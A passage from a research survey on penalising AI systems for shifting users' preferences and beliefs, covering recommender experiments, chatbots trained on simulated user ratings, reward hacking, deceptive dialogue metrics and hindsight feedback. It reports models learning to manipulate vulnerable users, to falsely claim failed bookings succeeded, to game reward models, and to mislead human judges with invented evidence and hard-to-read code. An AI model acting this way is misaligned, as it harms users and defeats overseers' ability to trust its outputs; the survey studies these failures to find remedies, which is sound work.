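Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They describe each item by a list of features, x, and a user's preferences at step t by a list of weights, u_t. The user's engagement is x · u_t, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If a user gives politics a weight of 0.6 and sport a weight of 0.2, a purely political article scores 0.6.

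A platform can't observe these weights, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them from what the recommender had shown and what the user had chosen. They assumed a choice model, a formula that turns preferences into probabilities of choosing each item. The network learned to output preferences for which this formula gave users' actual choices a high probability.

The network can then forecast the effects of a recommender that no user has used. It simulates the user's next choice, adds it to her history, estimates her new preferences and repeats. It can also estimate her initial preferences from her later choices, then simulate how they would have developed with a different recommender. The network would still give Alice and Bob the same estimates, though it can spread each estimate over several possibilities.

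### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be particularly harmful, and penalise departures from them rather than trying to define harmful changes. The crudest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how her preferences would develop if she could see everything on offer and had full control over how they changed. Nobody can observe such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one whose recommender picks items at random.

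The penalty depends on

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe],

where x_t is the item the user actually chose at step t, u_t is her actual preferences, u_t^safe is what her preferences would have been under the safe shift, and E[ ] is an average over chance. If she now gives a conspiracy video 1 point but would otherwise have given it −1, the video adds 2 to D.

In the experiments, the recommender's reward was the sum of three scores for the same chosen items. Let A be their total score under the user's actual preferences, I their score under her initial preferences and N their score under her natural preferences. The two distances are then D_I = A − I and D_N = A − N, so

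A + I + N = 3A − (A − I) − (A − N) = 3A − D_I − D_N.

Dividing by 3 doesn't change which policy is best. Rewarding the sum is therefore the same as rewarding engagement and subtracting a third of each distance. With other weights ν₁ and ν₂, the objective is

A − ν₁D_I − ν₂D_N = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)A + ν₁I + ν₂N.

If the weights add up to 1, the user's actual engagement no longer counts. If they add up to more than 1, the recommender gains when she likes its choices less, so a developer can't simply raise the weights to be safe.

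D has an advantage over counting changed features, because it doesn't depend on the vocabulary for describing items and preferences. Suppose a designer replaces every item description x with Mx, where M is any invertible matrix. For every user to value every item as before, her preferences u must become (Mᵀ)⁻¹u. Then

(Mx) · ((Mᵀ)⁻¹u) = xᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹u = xᵀu = x · u.

This is true of both terms in D, so D stays the same. For example, suppose a user's liking for long videos rises from 1 to 3 points per hour, while her liking for political content rises from 0 to 1. If a designer measures change by the difference in weights, the first change is twice as large as the second. If he records length in minutes, the first change becomes 2/60, or about 0.03, which is much smaller than the second. For a half-hour political video, each change adds 1 to D in either unit.

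However, D isn't a true distance. It ignores preference changes that don't affect the items the user chooses, so if a recommender ends her interest in politics and then stops showing her political items, D can be 0. D can also be negative, when she likes her chosen items less than she would have under the safe shift, and a negative value at one step can cancel a positive one at another.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose a user would have rated mathematics videos −0.2, but she learns to enjoy them and now rates them 0.8. Each mathematics video contributes 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the penalised reward. A cookery video that she would always have rated 0.5 contributes 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The recommender will rank the cookery video higher, even though she now enjoys mathematics more.

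### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting at around 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so recommenders could get more engagement there, especially at 270°. With random recommendations, users' preferences tended to drift towards 80°. A recommender trained to plan ahead for engagement drove them to 270°, and a short-sighted one pushed them in the same direction more weakly.

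At first, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the experimenters calculated the scores from the users' true dynamics.

| Recommender | Actual engagement (A) | Score under initial preferences (I) | Score under natural preferences (N) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
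| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement from items that users would on balance have disliked if their preferences had developed naturally. The penalty reduced D_N from 8.58 to 0.71 and D_I from 7.57 to −0.93. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company might disagree. The penalised recommender's engagement was only about 8% lower than that of the unpenalised short-sighted recommender.

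The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that training worked, because the sum was also the training objective. The plots of users' preferences are somewhat better evidence, since the preferences stayed closer to their initial and natural courses. But the simulated users had no welfare apart from these scores, so the experiment couldn't test whether this was good for them.

A company would have to train its recommender against a learned model of its users, so Carroll and colleagues also tried training against one. The table compares the true sum for each long-horizon recommender with the learned model's estimate of that sum.

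| Trained on | Penalty | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users themselves | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Simulated users themselves | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model of them | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model of them | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender was trained on the learned model, and the model correctly scored both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones. However, it overestimated the unpenalised ones, giving the worst of the four more than twice its true score. It also ranked the two penalised recommenders in the wrong order, scoring the one trained on the model itself higher. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if that recommender had learned to exploit the model's errors a little.

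The learned model had favourable conditions. It used the correct model of how users choose, though it still predicted preferences fairly well in a separate test with a somewhat wrong one. In half of its training data, the recommender acted at random 80% of the time, which provided plenty of evidence about natural preference shifts. Few real platforms would have that much data from random feeds.

### Random feeds and natural change

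Even with good data, a random feed may not show how people would change on their own. According to *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users tend to follow even random recommendations closely, so a random recommender may change people too. And without a recommender, people would find much of what they read through friends or searches, which are far from random.

The random baseline also reintroduces some dependence on how content is described. If a platform cuts one political documentary into ten clips, a recommender that picks items at random will show something from that documentary ten times as often. The users' "natural" preferences may then drift towards politics, though the platform has only divided the same material differently.

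Turning the recommender off doesn't provide a neutral baseline either. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm made people who had been using the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. This is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after switching it off.

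If a platform introduced a penalty today, its users' "initial" preferences would already include the effects of past recommendations, and the penalty would help preserve those effects. This is one reason Carroll and colleagues wanted to reconstruct users' preferences from before they used any recommender, which requires records that go back far enough. In their tests, the network estimated users' initial preferences about as well as a method that was given the users' true dynamics, but it was generally somewhat less accurate at estimating how those preferences would have developed with a different recommender.

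### Evidence from real users

Nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on real users or an independent replication of the simulation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platforms' policies restrict live experiments, which also tend to be short, and that the assumptions behind simulations may not hold for real people.

Assumptions about user behaviour can decide a simulation's result. In simulations for *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users who kept clicking at a fixed rate ended up with opinions distributed much like the recommendations, while users who clicked less over time largely kept their initial opinions. A penalty on preference shifts would therefore have a lot to prevent in the first group but very little in the second.

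Some researchers now use language models as simulated users. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 such users only action and horror films. After scrolling through more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. This resembles the known human tendency to like what is familiar, but a language model may reproduce it without changing as a person would, and the paper calls for further validation.

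The closest experiment with people reduced a particular kind of content instead of penalising change. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. After the extension moved hostile political posts down the feed for a week, people felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. When it added such posts instead, they felt about 2.5 points colder. Neither change significantly affected time spent on X or how often people reposted or liked posts.

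This is encouraging for platforms that worry about losing engagement. But it also suggests that a penalty based on states inferred from clicks could miss shifts, because feelings towards the other party changed without a detectable change in these measures. Detecting an average shift of 2 points took surveys of hundreds of people, and a model estimating D for one user would have much less data.

A real recommender also continues to learn after a developer intervenes. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed users "sleep reminders" to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo attributes this to the algorithm learning to recommend more of the content the campaign promoted, because users' responses revealed a strong demand for it. Carroll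 and colleagues trained their penalised recommenders against a fixed model of users and then measured the results. A platform that kept retraining both the recommender and the user model would also have to check that the penalty still reduced the changes it was meant to prevent.

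## Language models trained on simulated user feedback and on penalised reward models

Unlike a recommender, a chatbot can write anything, including a reply that exploits one user's weaknesses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' ratings teaches a chatbot to do this. Such ratings appeal to companies because they are free and reflect what keeps customers satisfied. In the experiments, language models took the place of real users and rated the chatbot's replies.

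### Four kinds of conversation

The assistant started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, it replied to a new batch of prompts, and another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The experimenters treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the assistant to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs a label on each reply instead of a preference pair. The simulated user's rating was the reward, so there was no separate reward model.

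About 128,000 starting prompts covered 28 topics, or "sub-environments", in four environments.

| Environment | The user's situation | User state at stake | Why harmful replies got high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Feels an urge to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Resolve to resist the urge | The user likes support for what they already want to do |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool returns an error | Belief that the booking succeeded, or that it is worth making | The user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it |
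| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Whether they do it | Users who do it have a good experience and then rate the assistant higher |
| Political-questions | Asks about a politicised issue | Confidence in their own view | The user likes agreement |

Within a few rounds, the assistant learned harmful behaviour in all four environments. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medicines from her pharmacy to sell. The trained assistant replied, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." When a booking failed, the assistant claimed success, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the action-advice environment, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and more simulated users made that choice.

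Only the action-advice simulation explicitly tracked what the user did next. A second model estimated the probability that the user would take the harmful action after reading the advice, and the program used that probability to draw the outcome at random. These conversations come closest to the influence incentives of the formal models, since the assistant got higher ratings by changing what the user did. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the conversation ended after one reply, and the simulated user only rated it. The assistant learned to write replies that could weaken a real person's resolve, though the simulation didn't model this effect. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour in all these simulations "feedback gaming", and think "tampering" better suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a user's values.

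Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes the problem worse.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Many people who tell an assistant about a drinking problem would not reward it for encouraging them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. Vulnerable users rated encouragement highly, and the assistant's notes described them as gullible or too dependent on it. The other users preferred sound advice, and the notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage them while still giving the others sound advice.

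Some invented ratings show why such a small group is enough.

| Reply | Rating from a vulnerable user | Rating from any other user |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 9 | 2 |
| Sound advice | 4 | 8 |

If the assistant can't tell users apart and 2% are vulnerable, giving everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 7.92, and encouraging everyone gets 2.14. Encouraging everyone would get a higher average rating than sound advice only if more than 55% of users were vulnerable. But if the notes reveal who is vulnerable, the assistant can encourage those users and advise the rest, for an average of 8.02. It gains five points in each conversation with a vulnerable user, however rare these conversations are, while the company sees its average rating rise by only 0.1.

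A change penalty has an advantage here because it applies to each conversation separately. If it subtracted more than five points whenever the assistant encouraged a vulnerable user, it would remove the incentive whether such users made up 2% or half of the total. However, the estimate of d must be right for vulnerable users. A typical user might ignore the encouragement, so a developer who estimated d from typical users would get a value near 0 in the conversations that do harm.

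An assistant can learn to target vulnerable users from an arbitrary clue. In one version, the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour. The assistant learned to encourage users who liked red, and did so faster than with notes about gullibility. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, so the assistant had to identify vulnerable users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. Hiding personal details from an assistant might therefore make its targeting less accurate, but it would then also harm some people it misjudged.

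### Filtering conversations and adding safety data

One remedy is to discard harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each conversation. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a low cut-off. In a fourth version, they treated rejected conversations as thumbs-down feedback instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

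In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The judge often missed such behaviour, even though it was given the error messages and a warning that users could not see them.

Filtering failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions. The judge removed the worst conversations and left mostly borderline ones, but training on these still taught the assistant to produce harmful replies consistently. A filter that accepts or rejects whole conversations gives full reward to any borderline reply that passes. A penalty that increased with the harm would reduce the reward for borderline replies too, though it would still miss any harm the judge missed. Current models would probably be better judges than GPT-4o-mini was, but they may also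 learn subtler ways to manipulate people when trained as assistants.

Williams and colleagues also mixed in examples from two public safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, but they improved the assistant's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. These tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since harmful training often left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. A company that relied on such tests could wrongly conclude that the added data had made its assistant safe.

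Reading the assistant's reasoning may not help much either. When the trained assistant wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### How realistic the simulated users are

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, since the booking tool consistently fails and harmful actions lead to better ratings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the user in most environments, but it was not realistic enough for action-advice, so they used GPT-4o-mini there. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people give feedback like the simulated users, because a model can learn to identify those people during training.

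This is a good argument that targeting could happen, but it doesn't show how often targeting would happen. The simulated users rated every reply, and the experimenters averaged over the ratings each user might have given. Real users rate few replies and are less consistent, so a company's data might contain too little evidence about a 2% minority for an assistant to learn from.

Researchers have since tried to make simulated users more realistic. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains simulated people not to contradict their assigned identities. A judging model scores each line for consistency, and training on these scores reduces contradictions significantly more than imitation or prompting alone. *TRACER* (2026) first trains a simulator on human dialogues, then has it talk to an assistant and rewards it according to how closely its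 intentions match a real user's from turn to turn.

A simulator could correctly predict when real people lose interest in a conversation but not what they come to believe. To test a change penalty, a developer would need a simulator that reproduces how different replies alter people's beliefs, moods and skills. This would require measuring those states in real people before and after they read the replies.

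### Penalties written during training

A developer who writes a penalty before training can't foresee every way an assistant will get round it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe Dynalize, a method that adds new penalties while training is under way. Each reply earns

r = r_RM − λ × (number of penalties triggered), with λ = 0.5,

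where r_RM is the score from an ordinary preference-trained reward model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of half a point means that 62% of judges prefer one reply to the other, so a single penalty cancels a moderate preference.

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, two to each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns in the higher-scoring replies and describes any that it finds in replies to at least two prompts. After checking for duplicates, the program adds at most one new penalty to its list. A smaller model checks every training reply against the whole list. The program retires a penalty once no reply sampled at a step triggers it, and may reintroduce it later.

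Baldo and colleagues trained a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps on counselling and on story writing. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. They measured quality independently of the reward models with two benchmarks in which other language models grade the results. Scores range from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for writing.

| Task | Training | Best score | Final score |
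|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. Eventually, about 60% of counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Stopping training when quality peaked would have recovered roughly three-quarters of the difference between the two methods' final scores (0.32 of 0.43 points in counselling and 4.1 of 5.7 in writing). But the developer would have needed the benchmark to know when to stop, and Dynalize reached a higher peak on both tasks. The comparison appears to be based on one training run of each kind per task, although the counselling result also held with two other judging models.

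Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They made about 15,000 preference pairs in which a high-scoring reply with no penalties was preferred to one with at least one penalty, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained model predicted human preferences with 78.6% accuracy, compared with 78.5% before. The assistant exploited the retrained model too, mostly through different habits, and quality again fell as the score rose. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which retraining helped more, cutting sycophancy from 67.6% to 43.1%, but reducing the reward for suspicious replies cut it to 36.4%.

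Although Dynalize's formula looks like r − λ × d, it counts features of a reply instead of measuring changes in the user. When Baldo and colleagues trained the assistant on conversations of up to four replies, with a language model playing the patient, the reward model and the penalties still applied only to the counsellor's replies, and nothing recorded whether the patient felt better or understood more. Reward hacking occurred as before, and the penalties again kept the benchmark score high.

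Of the 20 penalties in the main counselling run, five concern explanations and two concern reassurance. Most are narrow, such as a penalty for a short lecture that the patient didn't ask for. But an unrequested explanation of why slow breathing calms people loses as much reward when it helps a frightened patient as when it bores her. If several similar penalties are active, one explanation could lose half a point for each. The check for duplicates is meant to prevent this, but five penalties about explanations passed it during the run.

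Dynalize could also be slow to notice harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of prompts come from vulnerable users, as in the smallest group that Williams and colleagues tested. The chance that 16 random prompts include at least two from these users is only about 4%. The chance of this happening at least once in the 40 inspections of a 200-step run is about 80%, but on average it would take 25 inspections, or 125 training steps. By then the assistant might have been manipulating these users for most of its training.

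### Penalising a simulated listener's false beliefs

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalise an estimated change in the listener. In one of their tasks, a language model plays a seller who tries to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to view a house. A third model estimates what the buyer believes about the house after each of the seller's turns.

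They compare two ways of scoring these beliefs. "Deceptive regret" is the average size of the change in the buyer's beliefs per turn, in any direction. "Belief misalignment" is how much further the beliefs are from the truth at the end than at the start, divided by the number of seller turns. In the invented example below, the house has no garage, the buyer starts out 50% confident that it has one, and the seller speaks once.

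| What the seller does | Buyer's confidence afterwards | Deceptive regret | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is no garage | 10% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Changes the subject | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Says there is a garage | 90% | 0.4 | +0.4 |

A penalty on deceptive regret would treat the honest answer and the lie alike, much like penalising a good lesson because it changed a student. Belief misalignment penalises the lie and rewards the honest answer. When 20 people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness, their ratings correlated somewhat better with belief misalignment (0.79) than with deceptive regret (0.74), and less well with three measures based only on the seller's statements.

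Preference training alone doesn't reliably prevent false beliefs. In the house task, the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B had a belief misalignment of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of training raised misalignment in the house task but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.13 when the model gave nutrition advice.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task in several ways.

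| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained for task reward only, with KTO | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last version reduced misalignment by 78% compared with Meta's model. Abdulhai and colleagues say performance did not suffer significantly, although the task reward was a quarter lower. The penalty may not have caused that drop, since the version trained only for task reward also scored 0.40. Imitating filtered dialogues removed about half of the misalignment and left the task reward almost unchanged, so it may be the better choice where some misalignment is acceptable. Results for all the versions varied a lot between dialogues, and the tests used simulated listeners, so it is unclear whether human buyers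 would have ended up with more accurate beliefs.

Calculating belief misalignment also requires a list of true facts. The experimenters had one for each house, but a developer will not have one for a conversation about a user's marriage. The measure gives each listed fact equal weight, so being wrong about whether a house has a garage counts as much as being wrong about a far less important feature.

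The measure can also miss omissions because its baseline is the listener's starting belief, much as a path-specific objective with a fixed starting state misses flattery that fits an existing belief. If the buyer is already 90% sure that the house has a garage and the seller changes the subject, her belief doesn't change and the penalty is 0. If the baseline were instead what she would believe after an honest answer, say 10% confidence, changing the subject would add 0.8 to the penalty.

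### Rewarding a simulated user's mood and trust

Other researchers reward an assistant for changing a simulated user in a chosen direction. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users in 2,222 emotional situations, such as a bereavement or an argument about the assistant's mistake. After each reply, the simulator updated two scores between 0 and 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for how willing they were to trust the assistant and keep talking to it.

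For each situation, Zhu and colleagues set a realistic good outcome and a bad one. On each scale, the final state scores 0 if it is unchanged, +1 if it reaches the good outcome and −1 if it reaches the bad one. The reward is the average of the scores on the two scales. Suppose a user's anger starts at 80 with a target of 30, and their trust starts at 10 with a target of 50. If they finish with anger at 55 and trust at 20, the scores are 25/50 = 0.5 and 10/40 = 0.25, so the reward is 0.375.

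Comforting the user therefore earns reward instead of a penalty, and the targets limit the reward for pleasing them. Reducing the anger from 30 to 0 would not improve the final score. When a user presses the assistant to abandon a justified refusal, the target is less frustration rather than satisfaction.

Training on these scores raised Qwen3-8B's average from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 100 means reaching every target. When a model from another company played the users, the average rose from −23.7 to +16.6, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the simulator used in training. An assistant trained only on the final states, without the changes after each reply, reached −4.9 because the reward didn't distinguish which replies had helped.

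People who compared 15 existing models ranked them much as the simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.82. However, this comparison did not include the newly trained models, so it can't show whether their higher scores would mean better moods in real users.

*MIMESIS* (2026) uses a simulated user's private thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on each of the assistant's replies. The notes guide training, but the assistant sees only the conversation when it replies. Unlike a mood score, such notes could record that a user has come to believe a false promise.

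If an assistant calms an angry customer by promising a refund that will never arrive, the two numbers in EIBench may be the same as if it had solved the problem. A penalty for false beliefs could catch this if the developer knows the promise is false. It would not catch an assistant that made a lonely user trust it so much that she stopped calling her friends. She might hold no false belief about the assistant, and her better mood and greater trust would both count as success.

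## Experiments and analyses on the people who give the judgements

Unlike simulated users, who rate replies as their designers instruct, real judges get tired, run short of time and hold false beliefs, and a reward model learns from whatever they choose. A preference label records only that one person, at one moment, with limited information and a particular question to answer, picked one reply over another. Developers can vary all of these conditions, so they might be able to make labels reflect more of a reply's effect on the user.

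### How strongly agreement predicts approval

To find out what judges reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd-workers' choices. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or empathetic and which better matched the user's views. They then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

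where φᵢ is +1 if feature i favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap written as a sum over features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful replies were also more likely to win.

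A six-point preference can have a large effect because strong training exaggerates judges' preferences. If judges choose the agreeing one of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time, and the base model produces both equally often, the ideal policy gives the agreeing reply 67% of the time when β = 3 and 92% when β = 10.

The regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the margin in favour of agreement in HH-RLHF was larger than average, at 14.5 points, when the user had made a valid factual claim.

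The effect of stakes differed between datasets. Among the HH-RLHF crowd-workers, the margin in favour of agreement fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 points on high-stakes claims. In Chatbot Arena, where users judge the replies to their own prompts, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points. If users of ordinary assistants behave like those in Chatbot Arena, their labels may favour agreement most where a false belief could do the most damage. However, some of the high-stakes claims are valid, and the datasets differ in other ways too.

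### Judges who accept more wrong answers

Agreement bias concerns what judges like. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval also makes judges worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version produced them.

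For the passages, 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the text in front of them and three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The table shows how the results changed after RLHF. The passage model was trained twice, once with a reward model built for that task and once with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how the students checked code. "Wrong answers accepted" covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

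| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first row, judges choosing between two answers did worse than chance after RLHF. They don't seem to have tried less hard, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the passage model and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones. After RLHF, the passage model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the judges' own tests.

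*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that faults in the training setup may explain much of this. In the passage task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained saw only a short extract, and 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it, according to a check with GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack information too, but their paper does not mention this.

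Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two rows. Their result leaves little doubt that the original setup encouraged empty persuasion. The judges did make mistakes, but the study is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF would cause such mistakes.

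Information about effects on users is normally missing, though, because neither the judge nor the reward model has access to what happens to the user after the conversation. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback from users rather than paid annotators has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

### Judging after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for the label later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish a judge's foresight value, which depends on what she expects to happen, from a hindsight value, which depends on what does happen or what a simulator predicts. In simplified form,

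foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) U(s),

where s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is how well things would then go for the user. The probabilities b(s) are the judge's beliefs after the conversation, and w(s) are those of a simulator that has not read it.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant falsely says that one model has 8K and leaves her 90% sure of it, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0 either way. The lie therefore gets a higher label than the honest answer if she judges immediately, using foresight value, but a lower one if she judges in hindsight.

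Liang and colleagues trained assistants to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. The assistant saw a table of each option's features, but the user had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated what happened after the user's decision, and judged which of two assistants had served the user better. With immediate labels, simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. With hindsight labels, satisfaction and true value both rose.

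They then tested two of the shopping assistants on 200 people, 100 per assistant. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate labels | Assistant trained on hindsight labels |
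|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the item | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. This is strong evidence that users can approve at first of answers that lead to bad outcomes, at least for claims they soon get to check. It is weaker evidence for training on people's own delayed ratings, because a language model supplied all the training labels.

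The fall between the two ratings also suggests a more selective penalty than one on every change. If r is the first rating and h the later one, subtracting λ times the fall gives

r − λ(r − h) = (1 − λ)r + λh.

With λ = 1, only the later rating counts, so a lesson that greatly changes a student is not penalised if she still values it later.

Ratings given in hindsight can still miss bad advice. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a shopper had no reason to lower her rating if the assistant had talked her out of a good purchase. Luck also affects outcomes, so someone who wins the lottery after an assistant persuaded her to buy a ticket may rate that bad advice highly. Averaging over many buyers would correct for luck, but a developer may have few delayed ratings for rare and serious decisions.

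The simulator also has to be independent of the assistant's claims. This is possible for a television's resolution, which stays the same whatever anyone says about it. But whether a user becomes more skilled or more dependent depends on the conversation, so the simulator would have to take the conversation as input, and a persuasive reply could distort its predictions too.

Hindsight is also better at correcting mistaken expectations than at correcting altered preferences. Liang and colleagues assume that the user's underlying preferences stay fixed, and their participants were told what they needed. In an earlier example, a recommender turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would still give his conversion a high score a year later.

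### Telling judges which standard to use

A developer could also tell judges what to consider, without changing the timing. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to choose by a stated rule. Their participants compared short routes in a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 per coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Everyone learned the scoring first, so the experiments tried to change only how people expressed what they valued.

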